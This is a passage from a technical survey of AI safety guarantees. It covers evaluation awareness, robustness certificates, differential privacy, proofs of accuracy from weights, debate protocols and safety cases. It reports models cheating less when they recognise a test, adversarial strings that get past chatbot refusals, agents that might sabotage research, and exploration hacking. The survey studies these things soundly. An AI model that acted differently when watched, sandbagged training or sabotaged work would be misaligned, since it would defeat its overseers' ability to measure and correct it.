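How much models change their behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. A small experiment with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave the model a task that tempts models to cheat, and it took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 percent.

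The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task and the most promising wording from earlier work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They still show how a test could mislead. If 10,000 runs with the extra line had given the same 7 percent, the exact upper limit would have been about 7.4 percent. That limit would have been correct for runs with the line, but the model cheated almost five times as often without it. The rate in real work could differ from both, since the runs without the line were also a test, and Fable 5.2 may have recognized some of them as tests.

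Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavioural audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

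One possible remedy is to interfere with the model's ability to recognize tests. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it may not work on models that weren't built for the experiment.

The other remedy is to check a sample of real conversations after release. Because the sample comes from real use, the 3/n rule applies to the period it covers, even if the model is good at recognizing tests. But any failures found this way have already reached users, and the checkers must be able to tell when something went wrong. After testing unreleased models, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make such checking possible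 are weakening.

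## Certificates of robustness, privacy and verified accuracy

Robustness certificates are proven guarantees about how a model handles inputs altered on purpose, and differential privacy is a proven limit on what a model reveals about the people in its training data. A test on random examples provides neither. A third kind of proof derives a network's average accuracy from its weights instead of from a sample. All three guarantees can be vacuous for models of realistic size.

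### Randomized smoothing

An attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a given picture, no change up to a certain size, called the certified radius, alters the answer. Researchers usually measure this size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1.

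Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard radius for a method that works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier gives the top answer on a noisy copy with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. No change smaller than

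R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can then alter the result. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Cohen and colleagues replace p₂ with its largest possible value, 1 − p₁, which simplifies the radius to σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5 and a top answer that wins 99 percent of the time, the radius is 1.16.

The proof is based on the classifier that would help the attacker most. Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which lowers the top answer's probability most if the boundary between the two answers is flat and perpendicular to the shift. In that case, a shift of length s lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − s/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a shift of 1 lowers it from 99 to 63 percent, so the top answer still wins. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size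 or design. No larger radius can be guaranteed for every classifier with the same probabilities.

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence limit. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the certified radius is only 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.8σ with 100,000 and about 4.3σ with a million. Certifying a much larger radius in practice means adding more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognize.

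Getting an answer without a certificate takes much less computing time. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the software gave no answer for 12 percent of the pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can make this share much larger, even within the certified radius.

The table gives the 2019 results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius.

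| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time, so all these guarantees are non-vacuous, but the radii are small. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255, or all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour picture by less than one level each.

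### Certificates for larger networks

Better training soon improved these figures. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that training on pictures altered to fool the smoothed classifier raised certified accuracy from 49 to 56 percent at a radius of about 0.5. Later methods remove the noise before classification with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), diffusion-based methods still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, although the paper's own method runs 9 to 12 times faster.

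The main alternative to smoothing uses the network's Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the output can change, and needs no sampling. If the output is at a distance f from the decision threshold, no change to the input smaller than f/K can alter the answer. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on K, but overestimates compound. If the estimate for each of 32 layers is 50 percent too high, the product is too high by a factor of about 430,000, and the certified radius f/K is too small by the same factor.

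Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by building the network from steps that can't increase the distance between two inputs, mostly rotations and shifts that preserve it exactly. K is then at most 1 for the whole network. They trained versions with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. At a radius of 1, the largest version has a certified accuracy of 22.4 percent on ImageNet, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier network. Without an attack, it classifies 41.0 percent of pictures correctly. A second version, trained for a radius of 0.14, has a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent and an accuracy of 57.0 percent without an attack.

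So at a radius of 1, the best network of this type still certifies fewer pictures than smoothing did in 2019. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands of runs per picture and that even a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate is unacceptable for security. The number of runs is a real drawback, but the chance of error is easier to reduce. When all the noisy copies agree, doubling the number of copies lowers that chance to one in a million at the same radius.

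Larger networks improve certified accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with 400 classes, making the network 16 times larger raised it from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Even tiny images remain difficult to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares methods that certify against a limited change to every pixel value in CIFAR-10. The best certified accuracy it lists is 65 percent for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255, and about 40 percent for changes of up to 8 levels.

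All these results concern image classifiers. Researchers have also certified some text classifiers against a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced symbols. But people who attack chatbots don't need to keep their changes small. In Szyller's example, a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb until the user adds a string of nonsense characters to the request. An attacker can also rewrite the whole request, which takes it far outside any small radius.

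### Whether certified robustness means security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Their central point is that a certificate concerns the distance to the nearest picture with a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. A classifier that gives every picture the same label with probability 0.75 would receive a certificate for every picture and still be useless. An attacker's altered picture can also be certified, so a user can't tell from a certified answer whether someone has tampered with the input.

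Certificates may even help attackers. An attacker who can see the certified radius can skip every change within it, and Cullen and colleagues cite their own earlier work that used this information to guide attacks. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

They also point out that attackers can choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover. Rotating a picture slightly changes many pixel values by a lot, so the rotated picture falls outside the radius although a person would hardly notice the change. A radius also means little unless we know how far apart the pictures in a collection are, since all the others might lie within a distance of 2 from a given picture, or none might.

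Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other defences. The second is that the methods are still meant for experts, who should understand their limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that managers and customers will eventually rely on the same claims.

A better reply to their central point is that if we know attackers can't change a picture by more than 0.5, a certificate of that radius does show that no attack has changed the answer. Suppose the classifier is right about an original picture, and an attacker alters it until the answer is wrong. If the altered picture has a certificate of radius 0.5, every picture within that distance gets the same wrong answer, so the original must be more than 0.5 away, which is beyond the attacker's limit. Under that limit,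 certified accuracy is informative too, because it gives the share of pictures that will be classified correctly whatever the attacker does.

Cullen and colleagues grant that the guarantee works against an attacker with a known limit. The disagreement is about whether anyone knows that limit. Assuming a known limit might be realistic for a camera inside a sealed machine, where only slight interference is possible, but not for a website where strangers can upload any picture.

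### Differential privacy

The first robustness proofs for smoothing, by Lecuyer and colleagues, used inequalities from differential privacy. Smoothing adds enough noise to hide a limited change to the input, just as differential privacy adds enough noise to hide the presence or absence of one record in the training data.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formal definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a randomized training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

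Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The guarantee covers everything anyone later computes from the trained model without going back to the data. It also holds against attackers who already know all the other records.

Szyller illustrates the idea with a survey. Each person tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise answers yes or no at random. People whose true answer is yes say yes with probability 3/4, and the others say yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes, but each person can plausibly deny that the answer they gave was true.

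If we ignore δ, seeing the trained model can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε. For ε = 2, even odds become at most 7.4 to 1, or 88 percent confidence. For ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 to 1, or 99.97 percent. The table also shows the limits for an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-thousand estimate that the record was included.

| ε | Highest confidence, starting at 50% | Highest confidence, starting at 0.1% |
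|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 99.99% |

A guarantee with ε = 8 is non-vacuous because the limit stays below certainty, but it would not reassure a patient whose employer already thinks there is an even chance that the patient's record is in a clinic's data. Szyller defends large values, arguing that large but measurable leakage is better than unlimited leakage. This is a reasonable comparison with ordinary training, which has no finite ε, but it doesn't make the limit informative.

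The other number, δ, can also make the guarantee useless. A procedure that picks one of N records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. People therefore usually want δ to be far below 1/N.

### VaultGemma and the cost of privacy

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest openly available language model with privacy protection throughout its training, at one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the model's privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

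At each training step, the software takes a random batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and calculates how each sequence would change the weights. It shrinks any change that exceeds a maximum length, sums the results and adds Gaussian noise. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.61 times the maximum length, so it largely hides a single sequence's contribution. If the 13 trillion tokens of training data fill about 12.7 billion sequences, each one is used in about four of the 100,000 steps. The batches have to be very large because the noise affects all billion weights and would otherwise obscure what the sequences have in common.

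With 12.7 billion sequences, 1/N is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly less than VaultGemma's δ. A procedure that released one random training sequence would therefore satisfy the two published numbers. VaultGemma's training doesn't do that, since it adds noise at every step, but readers can only learn this from the method.

The protection applies to one sequence, not one person or one document. Google's researchers sampled some documents up to seven times and treated the copies as separate records. They also split long documents across several sequences. The limit for k sequences together is k × ε. At ε = 2, a letter that appears in four sequences has a limit of 8, so an attacker who starts at even odds could become as much as 99.97 percent certain. The limit for a public figure mentioned on thousands of pages is effectively vacuous.

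The table compares the model's accuracy on four standard tests with that of GPT-2 (2019) and an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not listed |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

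Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as good as those ordinary training produced five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older design and data.

Private training may also make models less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that VaultGemma, their example of private pretraining, wrote less accurate articles than the ordinary Gemma models. They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that didn't exist when it was first trained. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics and had another model check each claim.

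For articles about AI, 37.7 percent of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent with ε = 16 and 31.6 percent with ε = 8. The model scored 32.9 percent before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 did not measurably help. The drop from ordinary fine-tuning to ε = 16 was not statistically significant, but human checkers also found a drop. In the better articles, they found support in the source for 54 percent of claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32 percent with ε = 16.

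A private model can't learn much from a single record, and these models filled the resulting gaps with false statements rather than leaving out rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more candidate words, including wrong ones. Perplexity didn't reveal the problem, since the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one while getting more facts wrong.

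These developers give up accuracy for a formal limit that, at ε = 8 or 16, hardly restrains an attacker who starts at even odds. Private fine-tuning also does not protect the original training data. Whether it is worth the lost accuracy depends on how far actual leakage falls below the proven limit.

### How audits measure leakage

An auditor trains a model many times, sometimes with a particular record and sometimes without it, and lets an attack guess which is which. The definition of differential privacy requires that

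rate of correct alarms ≤ e^ε × rate of false alarms + δ

Suppose the attack flags 20 percent of the models trained with the record and 5 percent of those trained without it. The ratio is 4, so ε is at least ln 4, or about 1.4. If the proven upper limit is 8, the true ε is between 1.4 and 8. For an attacker who starts at even odds, the highest possible confidence is between 80 and 99.97 percent.

If the first rate were 60 percent, ε would have to be at least 2.5. If the auditor had run enough trials to rule out chance, a developer who claimed ε = 2 would have made a mistake in the proof or the program. Szyller considers audits useful for finding such errors. An audit can prove only a lower bound on leakage, so the upper bound has to come from the theorem.

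The number of trials limits what an audit can detect. With a thousand models of each kind and an attack that makes no errors on them, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. The auditor could then prove only that ε is at least about 5.8, even if the model leaked everything. Training a large language model a thousand times is too expensive, but auditors can instead create many artificial records, toss a coin to decide whether to include each one in a single training run, and count how many the attack identifies.

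A wide gap between the audit and the proven limit can have several causes. The attack may be weak, in which case a better one could come much closer to the limit. The calculation of ε may be loose. The theorem may also assume an attacker who watches every training step, while a real attacker sees only the finished model. As with a loose security reduction, a better attack may or may not exist.

Google's researchers ran a simpler test on VaultGemma. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from the training data and compared its next 50 tokens with the originals. They found no matches, even when they allowed 10 percent of the text to differ, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages. This is good evidence that VaultGemma rarely recites its training data when prompted this way. The test doesn't measure ε, because an attacker may be able to tell that a record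 was in the data without getting the model to repeat it.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

A third kind of guarantee concerns one specific network and all its possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. Each reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. At the other extreme, an empty proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0.

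Gross and colleagues looked for proofs in between by working out how the networks function. A network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most. Because attention forms a weighted average of its inputs, the network must be correct on a sequence if it is correct on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, each with at most three different values. The proof only has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.

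The shortest proofs avoid even these combinations by bounding the parts of the network separately. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
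| The same, with a cruder bound on one minor part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. The last guarantee is vacuous because random guessing would be right 1.6 percent of the time.

Proofs get looser because they must allow for the worst case in anything left unexplained. In these networks, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention calculation, but that calculation multiplies several matrices. Approximating each matrix separately and allowing for the errors to combine in the worst possible way gives a bound on the total error that is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build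 up in a real network. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about typical errors, which would no longer be proofs.

The method can also show whether an explanation of a network is complete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and neither explanation led to a non-vacuous proof. A new explanation that combined elements of both led to a proof of at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. However, the proof was only three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs.

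Trying every input is impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2³¹² prompts of just 20 tokens. Short proofs would be the only option, but so far people have had to write them by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically using a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in all of a network's layers with one shared list of features.

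The paper applies this to a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds are non-vacuous within single layers of one type but vacuous for the model as a whole, because each layer can magnify the error from the layers before it and then adds its own. If every layer tripled the incoming error and added one unit, the bound would be 1, 4, 13 and 40 units after the first four layers. Training the crosscoder to rely on one main feature at a time reduces the error from interactions between features, but not enough to give a useful bound for the whole model.

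Other researchers prove more modest claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check, for example, whether a small part of a network makes the same decisions as a simple program over a stated range of inputs. It explicitly doesn't aim to verify whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a finding about a network's attention holds for all inputs near the one examined, in artificial transformers with up to four layers. It also gives an example of using such a proof to decide which parts of a network to remove, in a network with 1,218 parameters. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that proofs of accuracy and certified explanations still work only on small models. Even the story model, for which the full proof fails, is more than a hundred times smaller than the four-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues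 fine-tuned.

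## Asymptotic guarantees in arguments for AI safety

So far, researchers can derive useful guarantees from a network's weights only when the network is small. Theorems about AI debate concern the rules of a game instead of the weights, so they apply to models of any size, provided the models play the game well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on tasks too complex for people to check. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge who couldn't answer it alone decides who won. The winner gets the reward, and the hope is that honest models win.

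"AI Safety via Debate" proves its theorem for perfect debaters. With such debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem that a computer could solve with polynomial memory, even if the solution took exponential time. But perfect play can also take exponential time, so the theorem guarantees nothing about debaters that anyone could build. Later theorems limit the debaters' computing power, which makes it possible to ask how much computation debate would need.

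### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The task is a computation of T steps, some of which need a human judgement, such as whether a medical study has a clear flaw.

Suppose first that people always answer the same question in the same way. One model writes out all T steps of a computation. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows as T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. This version allows cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers. Without cross-examination, the judge's time also grows with the computation's memory use.

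*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the constants for a similar protocol. If a circuit of s logic gates can do the computation, the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion gates, that is 30 bits to identify the disputed gate and 3 bits for its claimed output and two inputs. This is a strong concrete guarantee, but a debater still has to write out a billion gate values, and people don't follow fixed rules as logic gates do.

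The 2023 theorem allows for inconsistent people by treating each human answer as random. If three quarters of raters would call a study flawed, the debater should state a probability of 3/4, and the judge tests a disputed probability by asking many raters. The number of human judgements grows as K², whatever T is, where K measures how sensitive the final result is to the human answers. If each answer's probability changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most K points. K can be as large as roughly T, but debate saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

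The published protocol requires 192 × d² × ln 100 judgements of a disputed step, where d is 150 × K, rounded up to a whole number. Even for K = 1, that is about 20 million judgements. For a task with 1,000 human judgements, having 10,000 people make every one of them would take only 10 million. The protocol also guarantees the honest side only a 60 percent chance of winning, so 99 percent confidence takes a majority vote over about 130 debates.

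Brown-Cohen and colleagues also produced a machine-checked proof with different constants, and advise readers to trust those constants instead. The figure of 20 million therefore doesn't show that debate has to require so many judgements, but it does show that "a constant number of judgements" can be far too many to be practical.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires a model to write out every step that a person might want to check. In recursive debate, which is shorter, one model divides its claim into sub-claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim.

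A dishonest model can exploit this with what Barnes (2020) called an obfuscated argument. Suppose it claims that a large number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both models can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so both know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding which one requires factoring the number, and the security of RSA depends on that being infeasible.

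*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that nobody has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, divides the claim into sub-claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this for several rounds, and a person judges the last sub-claim. In the example, Bob can call each of the ten claims 90 percent likely. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she gains little by disputing any of them.

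The protocol is useful only for arguments that small errors are unlikely to overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a conclusion holds if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its q sub-claims to be true, ρ is q. When an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, which is safe but unhelpful.

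The main result concerns an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds to it, and neither could gain much by playing differently. If Alice is able to give stable arguments and answer all the sub-questions in them, she answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium. For d rounds, q sub-claims per round and a question n bits long, one debate takes at most about

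q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ × ρ^(2d + 2) / ε²

calls to Alice's model, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

### A report with a thousand steps

Suppose the conclusion of an AI agent's research report depends on ten claims, each of those depends on ten others, and each of those depends on ten basic steps. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 steps could check the whole report in about a month. Suppose also that ρ is 4, the question takes 10,000 bits to write down, and an error rate of 5 percent is acceptable, so ε is 0.01.

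The formula then gives about 2 × 10²⁴ calls for one debate, even if the unspecified constant is only 1. At a billion calls a second, this would take 60 million years. The number of calls counts as polynomial because q is fixed in the theorem, which makes 2^(3q) a constant, though it is about a billion for q = 10.

A longer report wouldn't help. Each extra level multiplies the number of basic steps by 10 and the work the debate takes by more than 16, since the formula contains the square of ρ. Debate can overtake exhaustive checking only if ρ² is below q. With 99 sub-claims per level and ρ = 4, debate overtakes it at a depth of around 135, when the report has about 10²⁶⁹ steps.

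As with a loose security reduction, the number is only an upper limit on the computation Bob might need against the worst possible Alice, and a real Bob might need far less. But the proof doesn't show how to find a good Bob. It constructs his strategy with a procedure that requires the correct answers in advance, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure "cannot be run".

The theorem also had to be corrected, because an earlier version defined stability wrongly and this invalidated the main result. The three researchers who found and fixed the error have since designed a much more efficient protocol with Brown-Cohen, presented in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this protocol, Alice states whether each sub-claim is true, and Bob picks one at random for the next round. Bob may also object that the argument is too sensitive to errors,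 and Alice loses if its sensitivity exceeds an agreed ρ.

Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, without needing to know which ones are false. The weights add up to at most ρ, and any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, with no hidden constant.

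For the research report, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, so repeating the debate 293 times catches it with 99 percent probability. Each debate needs one human judgement, so people make 293 judgements instead of the 1,000 needed to check every step. With 99 sub-claims per level, 293 judgements would still be enough for a report with 970,299 steps. But if every sub-claim has to be true, ρ is 10 and the same confidence takes about 4,600 debates, which is more work than checking all 1,000 steps.

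The theorem assumes that the judge is always right. If the judge made random errors 1 percent of the time, an honest Alice would win all 293 debates only about 5 percent of the time. A more lenient rule could allow her a few losses, but reliably telling her from a dishonest Alice would then take about 1,500 debates. That is more than the number of steps in the shorter report, though still far fewer than the 970,299 steps in the longer one.

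Li and colleagues also prove that any method that can only ask the judge questions, and is right with probability at least 1 − ε, needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ judgements if every level of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ. This lower limit is 63 judgements for the 1,000-step report, which is no great obstacle, but about a million for a report with ten levels. Impossibility theorems about AI safeguards are often asymptotic too, so it is worth calculating whether they rule out anything at realistic sizes.

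### Will training produce honest debaters?

All these theorems describe what good debaters would do, but training still has to produce such debaters. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier work has largely ignored this problem. They suspect that an AI system's main advantage over people will be what it has learned about the world, more than its computing speed. In their model, the debaters don't know at first how the judge decides, and they learn only from the verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

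Each wrong verdict from a judge can cause several mistakes by the learner. For every d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that the best learner masters after d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. With d = 20 and a judge who is wrong 1 percent of the time, a model might be wrong on about 20 percent of questions. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, its error rate would approach 1 percent. The result is a reason to measure the effect of judges' errors, but it doesn't predict the size of that effect, because the problems are constructed and the lower bound has its own unspecified constant.

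In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question the need for two debaters. They think debate's assumptions, that the models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, may be unrealistic. They propose instead that a single untrusted model prove its result to the judge. In one version, the judge can check a random sample of the human answers, provided that changing a small share of them would not change the result. If more than 1 percent of the answers are wrong, about 460 random checks will find an error with 99 percent probability, however many answers there are. The full protocol must also prove that the model asked the right questions, and the stated bounds on the work it requires leave out constants and some slowly growing factors.

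This condition is close to stability. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-model method of this kind works for every computation. If a result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check every answer.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, outlines one for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for example by falsifying results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. Debate training continues throughout.

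Buhl and colleagues call their central argument an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. The table shows how much of the safety case would still depend on evidence about the real system.

| Claim | What mathematics could supply | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to play well | Proof that good strategies exist at polynomial cost | Training finds these strategies, and the models aren't holding back |
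| Models that play well are mostly correct | A debate theorem | Judges are accurate enough, and the arguments are stable |
| The error rate stays low during use | Limits on the harm between rounds of retraining | Retraining is frequent enough and keeps working |
| Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster | The expected number of bad actions | Sabotage would take more bad actions than that |

The gap in the first row may be the hardest to close. A model might deliberately avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward then falls a lot, the earlier result wasn't an equilibrium. They also leave the evidence for stability blank in their diagram of the argument.

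They require only that Bob need at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice, though they worry about "bad constants or exponents". The research report shows that this worry is justified for prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind. They expect their argument to work with other protocols, and the one by Li and colleagues would be a much better candidate at realistic sizes.

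The last row shows how small the error rate might have to be. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run, an error rate of 5 percent means about 500 wrong actions, and the sketch cautiously assumes that each one does as much harm as possible. Reducing this to 10 errors requires an error rate of 0.1 percent. In the formula for prover-estimator debate, ε would then be 50 times smaller and the required computation 2,500 times higher.

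Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". In the experiments they review, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but it hasn't yet done so when the debaters had little or no such advantage. They restrict the sketch to uses where a few errors can do only limited damage, and think the most dangerous future systems probably won't meet this condition.

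*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers tend to write one after development to justify releasing the system. The criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, whose argument includes the offline data centre and the continued training. But the sketch does assume that the company has already chosen what to build.

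### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers equip a system with a mathematical model of how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

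The proof may show that the system never violates the specification, or it may bound the probability of a violation. The definition also allows an asymptotic guarantee, such as a risk estimate that becomes accurate as computing power grows without limit. Such a guarantee would need the same check as the debate theorems, because a company has to decide using finite computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. They cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI tested for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

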